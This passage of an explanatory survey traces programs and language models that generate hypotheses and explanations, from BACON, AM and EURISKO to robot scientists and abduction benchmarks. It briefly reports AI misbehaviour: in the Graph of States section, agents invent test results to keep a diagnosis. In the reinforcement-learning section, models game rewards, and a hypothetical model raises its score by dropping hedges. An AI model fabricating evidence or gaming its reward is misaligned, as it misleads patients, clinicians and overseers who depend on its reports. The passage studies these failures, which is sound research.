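Heeffer also asked what BACON would have found in the data that astronomers actually had, which came from Ptolemy. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy's table gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees for incoming angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The steps between them are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and later steps keep shrinking by exactly half a degree. BACON.5 looks for this kind of pattern, so it would have reported a quadratic law, which is wrong. Ptolemy's figures were too regular because they followed an old astronomical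 practice of calculating tables with steadily shrinking steps. Kepler saw the same pattern in a medieval version of the table by Witelo, but instead of treating it as a law of nature, he inferred by abduction that Witelo had adjusted his measurements.

Simon and Langley answered that all of discovery is heuristic search and that BACON models one part of it. They guessed that inducing laws from data might take up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. On this view, choosing what to measure is another search, and somebody could write another program for it. This is a reasonable reply about machines in general, but in making it they concede that BACON does not choose what to measure.

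Yulin Qin and Simon tested the theory on people in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without revealing what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that BACON searches somewhat as people do. It also supports the critics, because if four of 14 people can find the law when given the right two sets of data, much of Kepler's difficulty probably lay in arriving at those data.

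### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that had no target. His Automated Mathematician (AM), completed in 1976, started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics for creating new ideas and judging which ideas were interesting. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in an hour.

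For example, AM reached the prime numbers by using two of its heuristics. One was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and inverting multiplication gave AM the divisors of a number. The other was to look at extreme cases, so AM examined numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later arrived at a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

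After about 200 discoveries AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that 62.5 per cent of its concepts were good at first and less than 10 per cent later. Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded because he wrote it in Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, a Lisp program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Without the comparison of items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of number. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to the code often yield meaningful mathematics. Lenat had therefore unknowingly chosen a helpful representation too.

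Others complained that it was unclear what AM had actually done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a success in its behaviour but a failure of method, because no follow-up studies had established why it worked or why it stopped working.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could alter its own heuristics as well as its concepts. Lenat applied it to several fields (*EURISKO*, 1983), and its greatest success was in a wargame called Traveller. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters, so no computer could try every fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had concluded from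 their own computer model that a fleet of roughly this kind was the best possible.

EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated battles between versions. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would explain the result. If more than one rule fit the past battles, it designed new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others, then simulated more battles to choose between the rules. This procedure is close to Peirce's cycle of abduction, deduction and induction.

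The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 tournament, the enemy sank 50 of these ships and lost all 20 of its own. EURISKO also had a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. It had found this design by accident, when the only survivor of a simulated battle was a lifeboat that the enemy could not destroy. Other advantages came from oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew after the first hit.

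EURISKO won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won once more.

Lenat's share of this work is hard to establish. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours he reviewed the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, though he also wrote that all the innovative designs came from EURISKO. A contributor to the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that even 40 per cent is too generous to the program, since Lenat was promoting his software. On the other hand, the winning fleet was very unlike the one Lenat had supplied, and he told Johnson that he had never played the game before the tournament. But he could have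 steered the program a long way through his regular selections without designing any ships himself. Nobody could check this for decades, until the code was found in a public archive after Lenat's death, as the page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports. EURISKO now runs again, but rerunning it cannot recover his daily choices.

In elementary mathematics, EURISKO repeated many of AM's results but found no powerful new heuristics. Lenat suggested that so many great minds had explored the field that simple methods had little left to find. Few people had explored the designs that Traveller's rules allowed, and EURISKO lacked the common sense about real navies that would have kept it near conventional designs. In the same way, it designed a new electronic component that performed two logical operations at once. Its original solutions came from what Boden calls exploration, in areas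 that people had explored little.

### Connecting two literatures

Medical research also has unexplored spaces, because nobody can read all of it. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, linked two sets of articles that hardly ever cited each other. One set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten and cut off circulation. It reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and over-reactive blood vessels. The other set reported that fish oil reduced all three. Swanson found no article that connected these findings, and he proposed that fish oil might help the patients. In 1989 a controlled trial by other researchers found that it helped people whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's was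 caused by another illness.

The method infers that A may be linked to C if one literature links A to B and another links B to C. Swanson, rather than a machine, made this first discovery, largely by reading and searching databases. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that lists the terms two literatures share. These lists can be very long and most of the terms are irrelevant, so a person still has to recognise a plausible mechanism among them. The method also cannot propose a B that neither literature mentions.

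### Inventing a predicate

Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, offers a way for a program to add to its own vocabulary. Its programs learn if-then rules from examples and known facts. Suppose a program knows who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn what a grandparent is. Using only the words it has, it needs four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. With predicate invention it can introduce a new relation, *p*, and learn three rules instead:

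- X is a grandparent of Z if X is *p* of Y and Y is *p* of Z.
- X is *p* of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is *p* of Y if X is the father of Y.

The program has invented the concept of a parent, though a person has to recognise it as that. Defining great-grandparents takes eight rules in the original vocabulary but still only three with *p*. Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine built an early program of this kind, CIGOL, in 1988. A program could define endless relations, most of them useless, so later systems often restrict the search with templates that people write.

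Predicate invention counts as creative abduction by Magnani's definition. But in this example the new concept only abbreviates old ones, since *p* just means "mother or father." An invented relation whose definition refers to itself can do more, as when "ancestor" replaces an endless list of rules, one for each generation. Thomson's electron differs from both kinds, because no combination of existing terms for glowing tubes and bent rays would have defined it.

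### Adam

None of these programs could carry out an experiment. Ross King and colleagues built a robot scientist, Adam, that could, and described it in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with machines that grew yeast and measured its growth. It investigated orphan enzymes, which must exist because the reactions they speed up take place in the cell, but whose genes nobody has identified.

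To form a hypothesis, Adam took an orphan enzyme and searched databases for genes from other organisms that encode an enzyme with the same function. It then looked for yeast genes with similar sequences. Each match was a possible explanation of how yeast makes the enzyme. To test one, Adam used a yeast strain that lacked the gene and worked out which added nutrients should affect that strain differently from normal yeast. It grew both strains with and without the nutrients and compared their growth statistically.

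Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Its experiments confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. King's team also tested one enzyme by hand in the laboratory, and the results agreed with Adam's conclusion that three genes encode it. But the team found strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses already in the literature. Adam had wrongly treated the enzymes in those six as orphans because its database was incomplete.

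All of Adam's hypotheses had the same form, that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. The genes and enzymes were already on its lists, so this was selective abduction, but some of the pairings were new to science.

### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

King later moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, which has no connection with David Chalmers. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a system there that forms hypotheses by inductive logic programming and uses language models to plan the experiments. It works in several stages:

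1. A logic program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. It found 735 rules, each describing a group of strains that lack particular genes.
2. A statistical model links the rules to earlier measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains. This gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
3. One language-model agent plans an experiment, another chooses the best of several versions, and a third turns it into instructions for machines.
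4. Robots grow the yeast for 20 hours and measure its growth and chemical contents.

One rule, for example, associated poor resistance to lithium with low levels of arginine, an amino acid. The system therefore predicted that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium, but it made little difference in the experiment.

The team evaluated nine hypotheses, eight of them about five amino acids (glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine). Growth changed as predicted in three cases. Extra arginine made caffeine more harmful, extra glutamate made the compound spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. The added substance accumulated inside the cells, as the hypothesis required, only in the arginine experiment. The nine are also a very small sample of the 1,933 hypotheses, and not a random one, because the system favoured those the statistical model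 weighted most heavily.

Some of the failures were informative. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast less able to withstand a strong sugar solution, but lysine made it more able to. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from another failure, in which glutamate and formic acid did not interact as predicted. The system used the data from that experiment to rank substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth, then tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. Growth in formic acid rose by 7 per cent for each millimole per litre of aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues believe nobody had shown this effect before, but they caution that both substances are very toxic to yeast on their own, which may have distorted the result.

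The ninth hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, needed no new experiment. The system found that an earlier test had used proline as a control, and the results of that test contradicted the hypothesis.

People still prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates between machines, carried files to computers that were not on the network and checked every planned experiment for safety. They had also limited the facts the system searched to things the laboratory could test, and had extended the standard biological vocabulary to express the hypotheses. When the team tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused an increase with a decrease.

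People also supplied most of the explanation. The system's hypotheses state that more of one substance will change resistance to another, but not why. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that arginine makes caffeine more harmful through TORC1, a group of proteins that regulates growth. They base this on the fact that caffeine inhibits TORC1 and arginine is closely linked to its activity. The language models had also proposed mechanisms, but the team made little use of those proposals.

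## How neural networks and language models produce explanations

Lindsay and colleagues saw little promise in generating hypotheses as English sentences, because the obvious programs would handle the grammar of a sentence but not its meaning. Language models overcome this problem by learning from vast amounts of text what people tend to say about a given subject. They can offer an explanation for almost any observation that can be put into words, without anyone first listing the possible causes. But they lack the kind of algorithm that made DENDRAL dependable, one that was certain to reach every candidate.

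### Sampling an answer to "why?"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The computer produces an answer by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If the text so far is "Why is the grass wet?", the answer will often mention rain, sometimes a sprinkler and occasionally dew, because people have answered such questions in those ways.

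This resembles what statisticians call amortised inference. Bayes' rule requires a new calculation over all the hypotheses for each observation. Amortised inference instead trains a function to map an observation directly to a distribution over hypotheses. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) explains that training the function takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each later query takes little. Suppose somebody simulated a million days using the probabilities given earlier for rain and sprinklers, kept the days with wet grass, and trained a network to predict the cause. The network would learn to give "rain only" a probability of about 0.64, the correct posterior, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

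Unlike the simulation, which pairs each observation with its true cause, text pairs it with whatever explanation someone wrote down, and that explanation may be wrong. People also probably write more about burglaries than about laptops left at the office. Sampling from a language model therefore approximates a posterior only to the extent that written explanations reflect how often each cause occurs.

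Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, addressed a different gap, between what a model writes and what its own probabilities imply. Take the sentences "The cat was hungry" (*X*) and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry" (*Y*). An explanation *Z*, such as "She ate a mouse", belongs between them, and its posterior probability is

P(*Z* | *X*, *Y*) = P(*XZY*) / Σ P(*XZ*′*Y*)

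where the sum runs over every possible middle sentence *Z*′. The model can easily score any one story, but nobody can add up the scores of all possible stories. And because the model writes from left to right, its natural way of continuing *X* ignores *Y*. Hu and colleagues trained a model to produce middle sentences with probabilities proportional to their scores. They then gave it five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. GPT-4 gave its sentences an average rating of 3.4, against 2.4 when they simply prompted a model to fill the gap. Their models were small, with at most six billion parameters, and they stress that the method improves inference and not knowledge. If a model has learned something false, better sampling will draw more faithfully from a mistaken posterior.

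Sampling many answers from a model does not guarantee a search of the alternative explanations. If the model gives the true explanation a probability of 1 in 1,000, that explanation has a 6 per cent chance of appearing among 64 answers. Sampling also does not check explanations against the world. Researchers have therefore added checks, which differ in what they compare the explanation with.

### Letting logic correct a network's labels

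One kind of check uses background rules. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) modelled their method in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* on how Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan numerals. Bowditch guessed which number each carved head stood for and checked whether the dates on the tablet then agreed. He first read one head as 9, found that this made the dates impossible, and eventually settled on 1.

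Their program received pictures of equations in which each character was a handwritten 0, 1, + or =. Every equation carried a label saying whether it was correct, but nobody labelled the characters. The program knew that equations have the form X + Y = Z and that calculation proceeds digit by digit. It did not know what any pair of digits adds up to. It had to learn to read and to add at the same time:

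1. The untrained network reads a correct equation as 11111. This does not have the form of an equation, so the reading must contain mistakes.
2. A search procedure guesses which characters are wrong and blanks out at most two of them, leaving 1_1_1.
3. An abductive logic program fills the blanks to give 1+1=1. To make this equation correct, it also assumes the rule that 1 and 1 make 1.
4. The network trains on the corrected reading, which tells it that the second picture is a plus sign and the fourth an equals sign.

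The assumed rule is false in binary arithmetic, where 1+1=10, but the program cannot detect this from one equation. It therefore looks for rules that fit as many equations as possible in a set of five to ten. Suppose the network reads another correct equation as 1+1=10. A constraint allows only one result for each pair of digits, so the two readings conflict, and changing the first to 1+0=1 would resolve this. The limit on blanks is also needed because a program that could rewrite whole equations could make them fit any rule.

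Dai and colleagues trained the program on equations of five to eight characters and tested it on equations of up to 26. Its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. Two purely neural systems trained on equations of up to 26 characters, but their accuracy still fell towards chance as the equations grew longer.

More than one set of labels often satisfies the rules. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared four ways of choosing among them, including choosing at random, and all four gave over 98 per cent accuracy on simple tasks. *ChatABL* (2023) added ChatGPT to abductive learning. The method still needs someone to write down the relevant rules, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for medicine or history.

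### Hypotheses that a computer can run

If nobody knows the rules, a language model can propose some, and a computer can test them on examples. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, tried this with GPT-4 on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows several pairs of grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and asks for the result of applying that rule to a new grid. Their method had four steps:

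1. GPT-4 writes 64 hypotheses about the rule in English.
2. To save money, GPT-4 condenses these to eight.
3. GPT-4 writes eight Python programs for each of the eight.
4. The computer runs every program on the example pairs. If none reproduces them all, GPT-4 sees the errors and revises the programs, up to three times.

In one puzzle, the rule was to cut out a small coloured shape and place two copies of it side by side. One of the 64 hypotheses GPT-4 generated described this rule precisely. Condensing turned it into a much vaguer instruction to "expand or duplicate" the shapes "according to the specified pattern".

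The researchers compared several versions of the method on 100 puzzles:

| What GPT-4 did | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Predicted the answer directly | 17 |
| Wrote programs without stating a rule first | 23 |
| Wrote programs from its own condensed hypotheses | 30 |
| Wrote programs from its own hypotheses after a person picked out a correct one | 33 |
| Wrote programs from a rule that a person had written | 45 |

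Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 on such puzzles, but the differences between the rows are still informative. GPT-4 found a correct rule for 49 of the puzzles and turned 33 of those rules into working programs, so it often failed at each stage. Stating a rule helped little without a program to carry it out. GPT-4 solved only 19 puzzles when it had to apply the rule itself, even if a person had written the rule.

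Wang and colleagues liken their method to importance sampling, a standard way to approximate a posterior. Importance sampling draws candidates from a convenient distribution, here GPT-4's guesses, and uses the data to correct their weights. A program that fails an example gets no weight. With one exception, programs that reproduced all the examples also gave the right answer for the new grid. This is partly because the puzzles use complicated grids, and a wrong program is unlikely to reproduce several of them by luck. Scientific data are seldom so decisive, and many rival hypotheses may fit them.

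*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models were excellent at proposing rules when a symbolic interpreter filtered out the bad ones. The filter matters because the raw proposals can be poor. In *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), most models got only 10 to 20 per cent of their hypotheses about vocabulary right. Evolutionary program search, which has since contributed to new mathematics, repeats the cycle of proposing and filtering many times and has the model modify the best programs so far. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) describes systems that apply the cycle to scientific literature. They retrieve related papers, draft a hypothesis and revise it in response to a language model's criticism. This criticism is a much weaker check than testing a program, because the critic may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the hypothesis.

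### Scoring explanations by their virtues

Most everyday explanations can't be run as programs. For these, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, went back to Harman and Lipton and tried to measure what makes an explanation good. Their system, IBE-Eval, worked on questions that offer two possible causes or effects of an event. A language model wrote an explanation in support of each option as a chain of if-then statements, and IBE-Eval scored both on four criteria:

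- Consistency is whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise and the explanation.
- Parsimony counts the steps in that derivation and the nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question or answer.
- Coherence is how strongly, on average, the "if" part of each statement supports the "then" part, as judged by another neural network.
- Uncertainty is the amount of hedging, such as "probably" or "might be".

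For example, suppose a man's shoes are wet, and the possible explanations are that he walked through a puddle or that he polished them. The puddle explanation takes two steps (a puddle puts water on shoes, and water makes them wet) and one new noun, "water". The polishing explanation also needs a damp cloth to carry the water, which adds a step and a noun, so it is less parsimonious.

A regression fitted to questions with known answers combined the criteria into one score. The option with the higher score was correct 70 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When GPT-3.5 was asked to pick the better explanation itself, it averaged only about 54 per cent. The human score was at least 90 per cent, but the researchers themselves answered the questions.

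Consistency was almost useless on its own, identifying the right answer only 51 to 55 per cent of the time. By adding premises, the language models could build a valid argument for a wrong answer about as often as for a right one. Explanations of wrong answers had about 6 per cent more steps and 10 per cent more new concepts. The fact that each step in a model's explanation follows from the last is therefore very weak evidence that its answer is right.

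Hedging was the best single predictor. It is not on Harman's list of virtues, and it probably reflects the model's uncertainty. In Lipton's terms, it tracks how likely an explanation is rather than how lovely. But the other criteria together still gave 68 to 73 per cent, so an explanation's loveliness did help somewhat to predict whether it was true. IBE-Eval did not check whether any statement was factually correct, and Dalal and colleagues saw models produce explanations that were consistent but false.

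### Keeping a record of the evidence

In real diagnosis, evidence arrives piece by piece, and the investigator has to decide what to look for next. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied how agents fail at this. Some stopped at a symptom instead of its cause, and others forgot what they had already ruled out. The most troubling ones invented evidence. One agent suspected a spinal infection, and when the MRI scan was negative, the agent claimed that it showed swelling in the bone marrow and kept its diagnosis.

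Graph of States separates the record of the investigation from the language model's running text. A graph stores the symptoms, the evidence and the hypotheses, and its links record which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. Every piece of evidence must come from an actual test result. Each hypothesis has a confidence and a level, with broad hypotheses such as "infection" at level 1 and more specific ones below. Fixed rules then control the investigation:

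1. The agents investigate the hypothesis with the highest confidence at the current level.
2. They move down to more specific versions of it only if it leads its closest rival by a set margin and has a minimum number of supporting findings.
3. If new evidence makes a rival of some broader hypothesis more credible, the system returns to that level and deletes everything below it.

The second rule is a practical version of Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough. The third makes the system give up conclusions when it learns more, as the observer of Tim and Harry should. In the spinal case, Graph of States abandoned infection as an explanation and turned to inflammation of the blood vessels. It then chose unhelpful tests and used up its budget before it could name a specific disease.

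Luo and colleagues tested Graph of States on 138 published medical cases and 150 computer failures at Lenovo, where some of them work. Every method they compared used GPT-5.1 and had to request test results instead of receiving them at the start. In medicine, a clinical researcher judged that Graph of States gave the right diagnosis in 40 per cent of cases, against 26 per cent for the best of eight other methods. For computer failures, where a language model judged the answers, the figures were 71 and 34 per cent. A medical case cost 12 cents, about a sixth of the cost with the most expensive method, so the gain did not come simply from more computation.

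None of Graph of States' failures involved invented evidence, compared with 22 per cent of the other methods' failures. But 31 per cent of its failures involved keeping a refuted hypothesis, often because the model failed to detect that a finding contradicted it. The model also estimates its confidence levels itself instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule.

The researchers removed 12 medical cases from the study because they thought the published diagnosis was wrong or impossible to reach. In discussing some of these cases, they referred to their own system's answer, which may have biased the comparison slightly in its favour. They also report that accuracy in medicine, as judged by a language model, fell from 32 to 12 per cent without the graph, and by the same amount without the rules for changing level. A single agent reasoning step by step, with neither, scored 21 per cent, so the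 parts of the system evidently depend on one another. The test does not show how much each would add to an ordinary agent.

### Reinforcement learning and the range of hypotheses

Hypothesis search, IBE-Eval and Graph of States leave the language model unchanged and check what it writes. Developers can also change the model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a verifier such as a program test checks each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. This shifts the model's output from what people would be likely to write towards what works. After training, the model's answers go unchecked unless somebody supplies a verifier.

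*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. The researchers compared trained models with the base models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right. The trained models won when *k* was small, but the base models won when it was large. Two problems and some invented numbers show how this can happen:

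| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training can make a model much more reliable on one problem while losing a rare idea that would have solved another. One study found that base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

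An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests one reason rewards for correct answers do not restore variety. They asked a model for a random whole number up to 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. Conventional reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers, but the distribution stayed lopsided because a common number earned the same reward as a rare one. When they instead trained it to match a target distribution, as they had for the cat story, its choices became almost uniform.

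Reinforcement learning may not have to narrow a model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. The 2025 comparison may also overstate what base models can do, since a model given 256 attempts can hit on a short numerical answer by luck. It used problems with known answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about hypotheses for unexplained observations. Still, the trade-off matters in practice for hypothesis search, where a model that gives its best guess 64 times is of little use, even if that guess is usually good. Prompts can have a similar effect. He and Chen cite a biomedical study in which showing a model more examples made its hypotheses correct more often but less novel.

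No verifier exists for most explanations, so Salimi and colleagues propose rewarding models for explanatory virtues instead. This could go wrong if the measure of those virtues is imperfect. When Hu and colleagues used a model's own probabilities as the reward in an arithmetic experiment, conventional reinforcement learning produced high-scoring solutions that did not use the calculator correctly. A model rewarded by IBE-Eval's criteria could raise its score by leaving out "probably", which would make its explanations sound more certain without making them true more often.

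## How well language models explain observations

Researchers tested Hypothesis search, IBE-Eval and Graph of States on different problems, so the scores don't measure how well language models explain things in general. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Most benchmarks for abduction require a model either to choose an explanation from a list or to write its own. Models score much higher when they choose from a list, but part of the difference comes from how researchers mark the answers.

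### Choosing the missing event

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, released by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues in 2019, introduced the standard test, a dataset called ART. Each item gives two observations from an everyday story and two events that might have happened in between. In one item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and later the couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The options are that they spent the day bicycling at a lake, or that they did not have time to do anything. The bicycle ride fits better, since a day off gives people time. The best model in 2019 chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people.

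Models have since more or less caught up. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues measured 87.2 per cent for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger benchmark, reports 94.0 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. That score is based on only 50 ART items, so two more mistakes would have put the model below the human score.

A high score on ART is modest evidence of abduction. For Peirce, abduction began with a surprising fact, and a quiet evening at home is not surprising. The item mostly tests whether a system can pick the event that makes the more ordinary story. A system can also do well on ART without writing any explanation. In AbductionBench's results, Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text, scored 86.7 per cent on ART.

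Longer mysteries are harder because the clues are scattered and some of them mislead. The survey compared the best language model on four selection tests with people's average scores:

| Test | What the model chooses | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | The event between two observations | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | The cause or effect of an everyday event | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| True Detective | The culprit in a long puzzle | 42.9 | 47.0 |
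| MuSR | The murderer in a long story | 68.0 | 92.1 |

The figure for True Detective is out of date, as Gemini-3.8-Flash has since reached 73.3 per cent on the 50 True Detective puzzles in AbductionBench. That is well above the average person's score, though the best human solvers exceed 80 per cent. The puzzles have been in a public dataset since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Jev scored only 36.0 per cent, which suggests that weighing many clues requires an ability that ART does not.

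### Producing the explanation

Diagnosis gives the clearest comparison between selecting an explanation and generating one, because a patient's disease usually has a definite name. On DDXPlus, a set of patient cases, Salimi and colleagues first had models rank diseases from a list. The right disease was among GPT-5.4's top three in 98.7 per cent of cases. When GPT-5.4 had to name three diseases without a list, the figure fell to 63.0 per cent. Another language model strictly judged whether the names matched, so differences in wording may account for some of the fall.

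AbductionBench extends the comparison to 27 datasets in ten fields, from medicine and materials science to cybersecurity. It tested eight language models on 50 records from each dataset, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and several models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. For two of the datasets, the models had to choose an explanation in one test and produce their own in another, using the same records. The average score fell from 84.5 per cent for choosing to 38.2 per cent for producing on ART, and from 82.8 to 47.5 per cent on e-CARE.

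These falls look larger than they are, because a model that knows nothing still gets half of all two-way choices right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1

| Dataset | Choosing (%) | Choosing, without lucky guesses (%) | Producing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
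| e-CARE | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.5 |

Guessing therefore accounts for about a third of the gap on ART and about half on e-CARE. The rest is still substantial, but it comes from both bad explanations of the observations and good ones that differ from the answer key.

### When the answer key has only one explanation

AbductionBench uses a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether a written explanation identifies the same cause as a reference answer. The judge must give a score of 0 to any explanation that names a different cause, however plausible. If the reference answer for the couple's day off is a bicycle ride at the lake, a model that proposes a long hike scores 0, although a hike would explain a quiet evening just as well.

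Marking ART differently gives nearly the opposite impression. In the survey, Salimi and colleagues had a language model judge whether each model's explanation was better than the human one. The judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanation 71.3 per cent of the time. On UNcommonsense, a dataset of unlikely outcomes, it preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to those of paid members of the public 84.0 per cent of the time. These figures probably overstate GPT-5.4's ability, because the judge may prefer the style of other language models, but an explanation it prefers to the human one can hardly count as a failure to explain.

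The problem also arises outside everyday stories. In ProofWriter, a model gets a set of facts and rules and must supply the missing fact that would make a conclusion follow. Often several facts would work, but exact-match marking accepts only the listed ones. GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 per cent by exact match and 61.6 on a measure that gives partial credit. It scored 99.6 per cent on AbductionRules, where the missing fact is short and the rules allow few alternatives.

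The number of acceptable answers may also explain an odd pattern in AbductionBench. Models matched the reference more often when they had to propose a hypothesis from a biomedical or computer-science paper (62.2 and 59.5 per cent on average) than when they had to say what happened between two everyday events (38.2 per cent), although research is presumably harder. A detailed description of a research problem probably leaves fewer sensible answers, or the models may have seen some of the papers in training.

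People sometimes disagree about everyday explanations too. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, by Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, criticises earlier methods for assuming that everyone accepts the same commonsense facts. Where reasonable beliefs differ, a model's score partly measures whether the model shares the beliefs of the person who wrote the reference answer.

### Counting the explanations that a model finds

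A fairer test of generation would credit every explanation that fits. HypoSpace, which Tingting Chen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, does this in three artificial domains where a computer can list all the hypotheses consistent with the observations. According to Salimi and colleagues, HypoSpace measures validity (how many of the model's proposals fit), uniqueness (how many differ from one another) and recovery (how much of the full list the model finds).

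The patient with a fever, a cough, a rash and joint pain shows how these measures work. In the covering model, exactly four pairs of diseases explain those findings. Suppose a language model, asked for as many pairs as it can find, gives five answers:

1. Measles and osteoarthritis.
2. Measles and rubella.
3. Osteoarthritis and measles.
4. Rubella and influenza.
5. Influenza and bronchitis.

Four of the five answers fit, because only the pair of influenza and bronchitis leaves findings unexplained, so validity is 80 per cent. The third answer repeats the first, which leaves four different answers and a uniqueness of 80 per cent. The model found three of the four correct pairs, so recovery is 75 per cent. If the answer key contained only the pair it missed, rubella and bronchitis, ordinary marking would give the model zero.

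Recovery matters because the true explanation may not be among those a model considers, a problem van Fraassen called the "bad lot". A model that always gives the same valid pair scores 100 per cent on validity, but it will be wrong about any patient who has one of the other pairs.

GEAR (2025), by Kaiyu He and colleagues, scores a set of hypotheses on consistency, generalisability and diversity, without using a list of correct answers. It applies where hypotheses can be written as computer programs. For the numbers 2, 4 and 8, the rule "each number is double the last" is consistent. So is "add 2, then 4, then 6", and the pair counts as diverse because the first rule predicts 16 as the next number and the second predicts 14. Rewording the first rule as "add each number to itself" would add no diversity, since it makes the same predictions. A program that only stores 2, 4 and 8 is also consistent,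 but it generalises poorly because it does not predict a fourth number.

He and colleagues also used these criteria to train models to prefer higher-scoring hypotheses. But a model could meet the criteria by producing many varied and consistent rules that are all false. GEAR checks predictions separately on hidden cases, but as Salimi and colleagues note, it has no task in which a model must choose between candidates. HypoSpace and GEAR also depend on a formal setting, whereas nobody can list every reasonable answer to an everyday question such as how to spend a day off.

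### Reasoning before answering

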